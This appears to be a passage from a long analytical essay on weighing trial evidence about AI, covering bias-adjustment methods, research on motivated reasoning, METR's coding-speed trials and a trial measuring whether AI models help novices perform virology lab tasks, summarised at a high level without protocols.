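If people have already lowered their estimates because of the trial, correcting those estimates for it would count the trial twice. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, a review of how health economists use expert opinion, makes the general point that Bayesian methods can consistently combine an expert's judgement with existing evidence only if the expert did not use that evidence in forming the judgement.

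If one person's error today has a standard deviation of 0.3 around a mean of −0.40, then a report of "half the time" is compatible with anything from about 59% less time to 34% more. The correction therefore works better for the average of many reports than for any single one.

### Adjusting a trial for its biases

Medical statisticians have developed a more detailed version of this approach. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) ask assessors to imagine an ideal version of each study, with the same aims but no flaws. The assessors compare the real study with the ideal one to find internal biases, such as people dropping out. They then compare the ideal study with their own question to find external biases, such as a different dose. In the programmer's equation, internal biases affect the estimate of *t* and external biases make up *d*.

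For each internal bias, the assessors consider how large an effect it would have produced if the treatment had done nothing. They mark a range they think is twice as likely as not to contain the answer. On a log scale, they use the middle of the range to correct the estimate and add half its width to the uncertainty as a standard deviation.

METR's developers chose the order of their tasks after they knew which ones allowed AI. An assessor might think that this alone could have made AI look anywhere from 5% faster to 10% slower. In log time the range is −0.051 to 0.095, so the correction is 0.022 and the standard deviation 0.073. The adjusted estimate of *t* is

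*0.174 − 0.022 = 0.152, with standard error √(0.079² + 0.073²) ≈ 0.108*

AI would then have lengthened the tasks by about 16%, with a range from 6% shorter to 44% longer. This one doubt hardly changes the estimate, but it leaves unclear whether AI lengthened or shortened the tasks.

Turner and colleagues tried their method on eight studies of anti-D, only one of which was a randomised trial. Anti-D is an injection that stops pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood from developing antibodies that could harm a baby in a later pregnancy. Before adjustment, the estimated odds of developing antibodies with routine injections were 0.28 times the odds without them (interval 0.17 to 0.46). After adjustment, the figure was 0.25 (interval 0.11 to 0.56). The adjustment almost tripled the variance, as if the studies had observed about 36 cases instead of 90, but the evidence still clearly favoured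 the injections.

An earlier method by Spiegelhalter and Best was closer to an evidence hierarchy. According to *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, it gave randomised trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2, regardless of each study's quality. Turner and colleagues' method takes more work, but it lets people with different knowledge judge different things. In *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, a later analysis, three statisticians and an obstetrician assessed the internal biases, while four people chosen for their knowledge of the treatment assessed the external ones. On an equivalent panel for METR's trial, statisticians would assess the order of tasks, and programmers would assess how their own projects differ from those in the trial.

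### Carrying a result to another setting

If researchers know why an effect varies, they can calculate part of *d* instead of guessing it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the effect in New York is the sum, over all age groups, of

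*effect in that age group in Los Angeles × share of that age group in New York*

The programmer could do the same with familiarity. Suppose AI adds 25% to the time for tasks in familiar code and saves 15% in unfamiliar code, and that 85% of the trial's tasks were in familiar code. If all tasks take equally long without AI, the average in the trial is

*0.85 × 25% − 0.15 × 15% = 19% more time*

If only 30% of her tasks are in familiar code, her tasks take 3% less time on average with AI. These figures are invented, but AI did slow the developers in METR's study more on the kinds of task they knew best.

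The calculation can go wrong if she uses a stand-in for familiarity, such as years at the company. At a firm where people change projects every year, someone with ten years' service may be new to the code. Pearl and Bareinboim give a similar example in which language skill stands in for age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier, the trial's average applies to them unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. Researchers can't tell whether this is the case from the data alone. They have to know how the difference between the cities arose, and people who know the setting may be able to tell them.

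Pearl and Bareinboim record this knowledge in a diagram of causes and mark each place where the two settings might differ. Leaving a place unmarked assumes that the settings work the same way there. A researcher who marks every place can transfer nothing from one setting to the other. They note that listing possible differences is safer for a researcher's reputation than committing to such assumptions, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

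These methods also need more data than METR's trial could supply. If 15% of its 246 tasks were in unfamiliar code, the estimated 15% time saving there would be based on 37 tasks, and its interval would run from 43% less time to 27% more. Researchers still rarely use these methods, even in medicine. Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025), in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, found 64 studies that had carried an estimate from one population to another. Only 20 aimed to answer a practical question, and the rest mainly developed methods.

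### Do the adjustments let in the analyst's wishes?

Whoever sets the size of a bias can determine the answer. The programmer can turn the trial's slowdown into a 20% saving by centring *d* on −0.37, or effectively ignore the trial by making the allowance very large. Medical assessors can do the same. In *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, which used Turner and colleagues' method to study diet and body fat, an assessor who thought studies of adults were irrelevant to children could mark a very wide range and so give those studies practically no weight. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation* warns that self-interest can distort experts' judgements, consciously or not, and reports that results varied between experts in the studies that tested for this.

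Turner and colleagues reply that analysts make even stronger judgements when they exclude some studies and treat the rest as perfect. Their method at least records the judgements, so others can change them and see how the result changes. They also suggest letting interested parties approve the assessors in advance and having people judge the external biases without seeing the results. Using the four assessors' opinions on anti-D one at a time changed the adjusted odds ratio only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.31. That is reassuring about this case, but the four assessors also wrote the paper and had discussed the studies together.

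These safeguards work well against hidden wishes but less well against sincere ones, and they take time. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) observes that such methods remain specialised tools, partly because published papers often leave out information that assessors need. Anyone who follows the debate about AI and programming already knows the result of METR's first trial, so they can't judge it blind, but they could still write down their allowance for the next trial before its results are published.

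The programmer can rely less on judgement by collecting her own data. If she flips a coin for each of 40 tasks to decide whether to use AI, and her times vary as much as those in METR's trial, her standard error will be about 0.2. If she then measures a saving of 15% and combines it with her estimate from METR's trial, the combined estimate is 7% less time if her allowance was 0.3, but 6% more if it was 0.1. With 160 tasks and the same measured saving, the combined estimates would be 13% less and 5% less, so she would expect AI to save her time under either allowance.

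## When is doubting a trial motivated reasoning?

Someone who dislikes the result of METR's 2025 trial can sincerely decide that it hardly applies to their own work and set most of it aside. Psychology experiments since the 1970s have found that people judge research more harshly when they dislike its conclusions. But some stronger claims about this bias have failed to replicate, and some of the harshness is reasonable.

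### How people judge unwelcome studies

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, picked 24 strong supporters and 24 strong opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford undergraduates. They gave each student two invented studies, one concluding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. One study used murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which conclusion.

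*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reproduces the results. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence as better conducted by 3.1 points, while opponents rated the other study as better conducted by 1.8 points. After reading both, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against.

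When the students had seen only a brief summary of a result, both groups reported that their views shifted towards it, even when it was unwelcome. Their views diverged after they read the details of the method and the criticisms of it, which gave them reasons to reject the result they disliked.

The bias in the ratings has replicated well. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got similar gaps, of 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, also found a substantial bias across four studies. In Masnick and Zimmerman's *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, 94 people predicted a study's outcome before reading about it, and those who predicted correctly rated its methods more highly.

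The claim that mixed evidence drives people apart has held up less well. The Stanford students estimated how much their own views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's views before and after has found that the two sides moved apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, call genuine polarisation "real but infrequent". Like the developers in METR's trial, the students seem to have misjudged an effect on themselves.

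The original experiment also lacked a control group, since everyone read the same mixture of studies. Guess and Coppock randomly varied how many studies on each side people read. Conservatives tended to favour the death penalty, but each study against deterrence lowered their belief in deterrence by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. Each study for deterrence raised liberals' belief by about 0.3 points. People can therefore rate an unwelcome study as poor and still be partly persuaded by it.

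Scientists show the same bias when they rate research. Jonathan Koehler reported in 1993 that graduate students in the sciences, and working researchers on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception, gave higher marks to research that agreed with their beliefs. The bias was larger for general verdicts on a study's quality than for specific questions, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. But *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021), a study of 1,096 psychologists, found that they did change their beliefs considerably after seeing replication results, though not by enough.

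Motivated reasoning can affect when people stop looking for evidence. Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) told people that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They told some that the test strip would turn green if they had it, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, people waited much longer when green would have been good news. In a second experiment, people judging a student's intelligence from a stack of mostly unfavourable cards turned over more of them if they liked the student.

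Suppose each check of an adequate trial has a 20% chance of turning up an apparent flaw. A reader who likes the result and makes one check has a 20% chance of finding such a flaw, while a reader who dislikes it and makes ten checks has an 89% chance (*1 − 0.8^10*) of finding at least one, even if both are honest about what they find.

### Are better reasoners more biased?

Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed that people who are good with numbers use that skill to defend their side. They asked people to read a table of results from an invented study, which was about either gun control or a skin cream. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of this kind of problem:

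| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 |

The table supports gun control, because crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without. A hasty reader compares only the number of cities where crime rose, 223 with gun control and 107 without, and concludes that gun control increases crime. Kahan's team randomly varied which answer was correct. People with better number skills did better when the topic was skin cream or the correct answer suited their politics, but they had no advantage when the correct answer went against their politics.

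Later studies have mostly not found this pattern. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team that replicated it, six that failed to and three with mixed results. The original researchers argued that the failures might come from small, unrepresentative samples. A 2017 guest post published by the Cultural Cognition Project, which hosts Kahan's blog, questioned whether one of the failed replications was a proper replication.

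The complaint about samples was a good objection because someone could test it. Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original study, from a panel that one of the original authors had agreed was representative enough. Across five political topics, people with better number skills were more accurate whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, the bias was about 19 percentage points among the less numerate half and only 2 points among the more numerate half. This is the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference between the two groups could be chance.

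People did show a simpler bias, in that they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Part of this effect could reflect what they already believed about the policy rather than what they wanted to be true. When Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for those beliefs, the effect was still about 8 points.

Wishes and beliefs are hard to separate because they usually point the same way. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes an experiment by Celniker and Ditto that measured people's wishes and beliefs before they judged a study's methods, and hid the study's results from some of them. Both wishes and beliefs contributed to bias in their judgments. But people may believe something because they want it to be true, or want it because they believe it, so measuring the two separately may not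 fully isolate their effects. The same difficulty applies to a programmer who enjoys using AI and is also convinced that it saves time.

### The case for looking harder at surprising results

A surprising result can be a good reason to examine a study more closely. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), gives the example of Cebes, who is sure that people don't have immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they do. In one version, Cebes reasons that the argument must contain a mistake because its conclusion is false. In the other, he suspects a mistake, looks for it, and finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses. He would have missed this if he had liked the conclusion, but he now rejects the argument because of the mistake itself, which anyone can check.

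Kelly points out that science works in a similar way. Researchers spend little effort looking for new explanations of results that their theory already explains, and a great deal on results that don't fit. A good alternative explanation weakens the evidence for the original one, so someone who thinks of one is right to find the result less convincing.

A surprising result is also some evidence that a study went wrong. Suppose a programmer is 90% sure that AI speeds up a certain kind of work. She hears that a trial is under way and thinks there is an 80% chance that it is sound. A sound trial will get the direction of the effect right 95% of the time, and an unsound one is no better than a coin flip. Bayes' theorem then gives:

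| Trial's result | Chance of this result | Her belief that AI speeds up the work | Her belief that the trial is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 79% | 98% | 87% |
| Slowdown | 21% | 59% | 53% |

If the trial finds a slowdown, she should trust it much less than if it had found a speedup, but her belief that AI helps should also fall from 90% to 59%. An observer who saw only her ratings of the trial, and not how her belief changed, might call her biased.

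If she then read an equally good trial with the opposite result, the two would cancel out and she would be 90% sure again, though she would still trust the second trial more. Researchers found something close to this in the death-penalty experiments when they measured people's views directly. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even people whose views move further apart after reading the same evidence may have evaluated it without bias.

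### Where the defence stops

Lord and colleagues themselves thought it could be reasonable to give less credence to studies that contradict a well-supported belief. Kelly objects that someone who discounts such evidence will believe whatever they happened to hear first. A programmer who had a good month with AI and then read METR's trial would dismiss the trial, while a colleague who read the trial first would dismiss the good month, even though both had the same evidence. The calculation above avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on the order of the evidence.

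Even someone who finds only real flaws should take into account which studies they searched. Kelly imagines hearing about a man called Leopold from a friend who passes on everything bad about him and nothing good. Each report may be true, but anyone who learns that the friend is leaving out the good should think better of Leopold. Similarly, a programmer who knows that she has searched METR's trial for flaws, but never searched the studies that found speedups, should doubt the trial less than her list of flaws suggests.

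Two writers from the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with reasoning well, have proposed tests that can catch this. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* starts from a rule of probability:

*belief now = chance of result A × belief after A + chance of result B × belief after B*

For the programmer, this is 0.79 × 98% + 0.21 × 59%, or about 90%. If one result would raise her belief, the other has to lower it. An expected result should change her belief only a little, and an unexpected one should change it a lot. Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule is the witch trials, where a wicked life was treated as proof of a woman's guilt, but so was a virtuous one, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous.

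Under this rule, people may scrutinise an unwelcome trial as hard as they like, provided they could end up accepting its result. Someone breaks the rule if they would have welcomed a speedup as proof that AI works, but take a slowdown only as proof that the trial was bad. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected rapid progress in AI, followed the rule when he responded to METR's slowdown result by saying that it had somewhat lengthened his timelines.

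Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Beware Isolated Demands for Rigor* is about standards that people apply only when it suits them. He imagines the philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief in the Old West. When ranchers catch him, Heraclitus argues that nothing stays the same from one moment to the next, so the cattle can't still be theirs. When he goes to withdraw his money, though, he expects the banker to recognise him as the man who deposited it. His argument about identity may deserve an answer, but he doesn't believe it enough to apply it to himself.

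Alexander's test exposes inconsistency but doesn't show which standard is right. Someone who rejects every trial with fewer than 1,000 people is consistent but will learn very little about AI and programming.

### Five questions for an objection

These arguments suggest some questions to ask about any objection to a trial:

1. **Would the speaker have raised it if the result had been the opposite?** People can't observe what they would have done, so their own answer isn't worth much. What they said about earlier studies is better evidence. The experiment that found a 56% speedup had developers write one small web server, so anyone who cited it happily has little standing to complain that METR's tasks were unrepresentative.
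2. **Does it say which way the bias runs?** "Sixteen developers is too few" could mean that the true slowdown was smaller or larger. "They were new to the tool" implies that practised users would do better.
3. **Does it predict who should benefit, before anyone has seen the data?** Almost any pattern can be explained afterwards. An objector who names a group in advance could turn out to be wrong, as Kahan's team did about representative samples.
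4. **Does it admit what the trial did measure?** A trial can be right about its own participants and a poor guide to everyone else.
5. **What does the speaker stand to lose?** This could be money or reputation, but also a way of working that they enjoy. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning is more likely when a belief is central to how people see themselves, and when the evidence is easy to read in more than one way.

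The answer to the last question can't show that an objection is false. Kelly mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick, who openly wanted to refute arguments that people lack free will. If Nozick found a real flaw in one, it would be just as serious if someone who hoped to disprove free will had found it. Likewise, the cardiologists' stake in stents didn't weaken their objection to ORBITA.

A motive reduces how much a reader can learn from the fact that someone objects. Suppose a company that sells coding assistants would blame any bad result on lack of practice, whether or not practice mattered. Its complaint then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim that practice mattered. The reader has to look at the data on practice, and the company's motive is a reason to search for data it left out.

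People often give an accusation of bias more weight than it deserves. In one experiment in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, telling psychology students that a researcher had a conflict of interest changed their attitude to the researcher's claim as much as criticising the data did.

### Enthusiasts, sceptics and the 18%

Eric Raymond, a well-known open-source programmer, said that METR's 2025 study looked "completely ridiculous" to him. He suggested that AI is much better at speeding up new projects than at improving large existing ones, and called this a possible confounder. The suggestion does well on the second and third questions, since it gives a direction and predicts that people starting new projects will benefit more. But it does not make the study ridiculous, because METR randomly chose which tasks allowed AI, and the developers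 worked on large existing projects in both conditions. Project size therefore can't have caused the difference between the two conditions. It can only limit where the result applies, as METR itself had said.

The programmer who blogs as lmorchard handled a similar conflict better. The trial contradicted the blogger's own experience from a month of heavy AI use, and the blogger concedes that "Maybe I've drunk too much Kool-Aid". The blogger then names differences that others could check, such as working mostly on new projects and unfamiliar code, planning each job with the AI in several steps, and switching to another project instead of waiting. The blogger also quotes METR's caveats and acknowledges being a sample of one. The weakest part of the post is the complaint about the trial's small sample. A small sample doesn't bias the result in either direction, and the blogger might not have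 mentioned it if the 16 developers had been faster. The blogger also describes greatly enjoying this way of working, which is a reason to be careful with any estimate of time saved but doesn't affect whether the projects were new.

Sceptics have had to answer the same questions since METR's update in February 2026. The 2025 result is still good evidence about how the tools of that time affected those 16 developers. But someone who cites it as evidence about today's agents, without mentioning METR's later view that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, fails the first question. They would be unlikely to accept an old speedup result from an enthusiast who ignored a newer slowdown.

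A sceptic can fairly object that the update's data are unreliable because developers held back tasks. But METR thinks this mostly hid part of the speedup, so correcting for it would probably weaken the sceptic's case. At least one developer had held back tasks in the first trial too. A sceptic who rejects the second trial for this reason but accepts the first is making an isolated demand for rigour. If they would also have accepted a second slowdown as confirmation, no result of the second trial could have counted in AI's favour.

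The people who shared the update as proof of an 18% gain made the opposite mistake. Anyone who had objected that the first trial's 16 developers were too few had a stronger reason to object to the ten behind the 18% figure.

A writer can repeat METR's warning and still overlook it. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower with coding agents* (2026) quotes METR's statement that its data are "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It then says that the early findings seem to show a "pretty significant" one, and that anyone who has used the newer tools knows the difference is "night and day". That may well be true, but it is a first-person account that METR's figures do little to support.

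Bowley, who corrected the 18% claim, also argues that for most teams faster coding is probably doing harm later in development, with less code reaching production and more instability. He presents this as his own view, based partly on an industry report by the software company CircleCI. But nobody randomly assigned the teams in that report to use AI, so a reader who agrees with him that METR's data can't establish an 18% gain should be at least as cautious about concluding from the report that AI caused the harm.

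## Are trials that find little danger judged by the same standard?

METR's 2025 trial was unwelcome to people who like AI coding tools. In February 2026, researchers published a trial that tested whether AI helps untrained people acquire laboratory skills that could be misused to make a dangerous virus. They found no clear effect. That result is reassuring, but it challenges people who have argued that AI makes such misuse easier, so they have a motive to doubt it.

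AI models had become very good at written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could use a model's answers to carry out a working experiment.

### Four successes against five

Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a lab for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

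Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. They had equipment and materials but no teacher, and they could not ask other people for help. The scientists who judged their results did not know who had used AI.

Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that models how someone would produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked with a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates:

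| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. If one more person with AI had succeeded, the two rates would have been almost identical. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

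The trial is more informative about the percentage-point difference in success rates than about their ratio. A standard method for small samples puts the difference between about 10 points lower with AI and 7 points higher. This is strong evidence against AI having enabled an extra 15 people in every 100 to finish, but AI could still have doubled a low success rate.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The actual rates were much lower, so by their calculation the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

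Other results lean towards AI. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. But the results for those steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has also passed the earlier ones. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at growing cells with AI and 63% without it (p = 0.025). That was the only clear difference among several comparisons, and it excludes people who dropped out after random assignment.

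To get a more precise estimate, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that it helps at 85.5%. If the model is right, AI may have doubled novices' success rate, left it unchanged or lowered it somewhat, but it probably did not triple it. The researchers chose this analysis after they knew how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

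### What the forecasters got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people, including 30 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, to predict the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts for the core sequence in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column shows the second figure divided by the first.

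| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 times |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 times |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 times (interval: 0.24 to 2.62) |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, overestimated novices the most, though the groups were small and the differences between them could be chance. Virologists may rarely see beginners work without a teacher, so their experience may have given them little feedback on how well novices do alone. But their forecasts imply an effect of 1.3 times, which is the closest of any group's to the pooled estimate of 1.42.

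All three implied effects lie inside the trial's interval. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed, but they may have been right about how much AI multiplies success. In METR's coding trial, by contrast, the interval excluded any time saving, including the large one experts had forecast. The biology result is therefore weaker evidence that experts overrate AI, even though it also surprised them.

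The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause a trillion dollars in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the institute asked them to imagine a future trial in which AI raised success from 5% to 25%, the median rose to 0.7%. As a group, they lowered their estimate when the trial found no large effect and would have raised it if the trial had found one, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

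### Larger gains on a computer

A second study, published the same month, found a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

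*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy was only about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The study also had weaker controls than the laboratory trial. Ten participants alternated between conditions in a fixed order instead of at random, and a few found some of the test questions online.

The two results are compatible. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post comparing them, argues that one study measured knowledge and reasoning while the other measured physical work. The same gap appeared in programming when maintainers rejected AI code that had passed a benchmark's tests.

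There is little other laboratory evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees new to laboratory work attempted a simpler experiment with or without an AI model. Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were short. As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with newer models.

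### Familiar objections

Most objections to the biology trial have a counterpart in the coding dispute.

| Objection | Biology trial | METR's 2025 coding trial |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong people | Novices, when trained people might gain more | Experts on familiar code, when others might gain more |
| Weak use of AI | Four hours of training | A short training session |
| Outdated models | Models from mid-2025 | Models from early 2025 |
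| Secret use of AI | Four people in the internet group admitted some use | Three breaches in 54 checked tasks |

The last objection fails in both cases. Leaving out the four people did not change any of the biology trial's conclusions, and the coding trial had few breaches.

People who know some biology can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, so AI may help them before it helps novices. This is a good reason not to treat the trial as a measure of all biological risk. One reply is that there are far more novices, so even a small effect on them could matter. Critics of the coding trial argued that experts gain least because they already know what to do. Both arguments about expertise may be right, since an expert programmer can often do without AI's advice, while a novice in a laboratory may be unable to tell whether the advice is good.

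The evidence on weak use is mixed. Forty per cent of the people with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells, but that comparison has a wide interval, and those struggling may have asked for more help. The computer-based study supports the objection better, because models working alone often outscored the novices using them. Weak use is not a flaw if the question is how AI affects an ordinary novice, but it is if the question is about a determined attacker, who might spend months learning to use the models well.

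The participants' impressions differed from the programmers'. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This may be because failed experiments gave the AI users feedback that METR's developers lacked, while those without AI never saw the models go wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

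### What the notebooks added

In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which gives evidence about the models' mistakes. They examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, which participants had to plan on a computer before doing any hands-on work.

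In the original analysis, 56 people passed an early planning step because they requested the right materials. But many also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 used a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given wrong advice, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer made the same mistakes.

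This strongly supports the objection that the models were outdated, because it identifies specific errors that others can check. It does not show how much a newer model would have raised the final success rate. Seventeen people had a workable plan and still failed, and the others might also have failed with a better plan.

SecureBio's staff also had a view to defend. Nine days earlier, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) had argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience offers little protection against misuse, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to write down or teach. They say that novices can learn basic techniques within weeks, although expert judgement takes years. They cite the many students who learn laboratory work as evidence, but those students usually have teachers.

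The trial supports part of their account. More than half of the novices without AI grew cells successfully, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But few completed the other two core tasks, so being able to do basic techniques was not enough to get most of them through the whole sequence.

### Did anyone change standards?

METR offers the clearest comparison, because it ran the coding trial and employs Luca Righetti, a senior author of the biology trial. Both teams published results that surprised experts, described them as snapshots and warned that newer models might do better. METR went further and said its second coding experiment likely produced an underestimate, while Righetti says nobody yet knows whether trials like Active Site's overstate or understate real effects. That difference is reasonable, because developers held back tasks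 from METR's experiment.

SecureBio's record is less conclusive. Its researchers helped run the computer-based study that found a large effect, and its staff then looked for reasons why the laboratory trial had not found one. Their objection is specific and can be checked, but the record doesn't show whether they would have searched the notebooks as carefully if the trial had found a large effect.

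Few critics have commented publicly on both trials, so there is little evidence of whether individuals judge them by the same standard. Their arguments can still be checked for consistency. A critic who treats the biology trial as proof that AI does not help, because its interval includes no effect, should draw the same conclusion from METR's second coding experiment, whose interval also includes no effect. And a critic who dismisses the biology trial because its models are old should not use the 2025 slowdown as evidence about today's coding agents.

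However, someone can consistently find the "weak use" objection more convincing in biology than in programming, because in biology it only has to explain why AI didn't help, while in programming it has to explain why AI slowed people down.

People can also agree about the evidence and still act differently. A safeguard that costs $1 and would prevent a $100 loss if AI is dangerous is worth having if the probability of danger is above 1%. A coding subscription that costs $1 and returns $2 if it works is worth buying only if the probability that it works is above 50%. A cautious company can therefore add safeguards on weaker evidence than a programmer would need to buy a subscription.

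Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the biology trial. It added protections because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. The trial does not rule that out either, since its results are consistent with a doubling of novices' success. By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had gone further, judging that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

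Anthropic also judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers accepted this conclusion without relaxing their standards. They objected that the judgement may have relied on fewer than ten experts and that no outside group had checked it.

### Slow trials and fast releases

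The main lesson Righetti draws from the trial, in a post for METR, is that AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a careful trial takes much longer. Four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, but the paper appeared almost six months after the last session.

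He doesn't think companies can run such a trial for every model, so he proposes running one about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. This would work only if a company could tighten its safeguards after a release and a few months of extra risk were tolerable, so it would not work for a release that the company cannot reverse.

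Righetti expected people to overestimate how much of an obstacle money is. The trial cost $1.9 million, and he puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The trial also took four people more than a year of concentrated work, and he thinks skilled staff are harder to find than funding. Studies of whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons would be even harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

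Righetti also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Safeguards can take months to develop, so a company that waited for the result would have to delay its next model or release it without adequate protection.

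## What should be believed about AI companies when no trial exists?

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If a better model speeds up that work, its successor arrives sooner and speeds it up further, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. The faster this loop runs, the less time governments and safety researchers have to prepare for more capable systems.

No trial has measured how much AI speeds up a whole company's research, and it is hard to see how one could, because there is no second copy of the company working without AI to compare it with. Researchers could randomly allow or forbid AI on individual tasks inside a company, as METR did with open-source developers, but they would learn about those tasks and not about how quickly the company improves its models.

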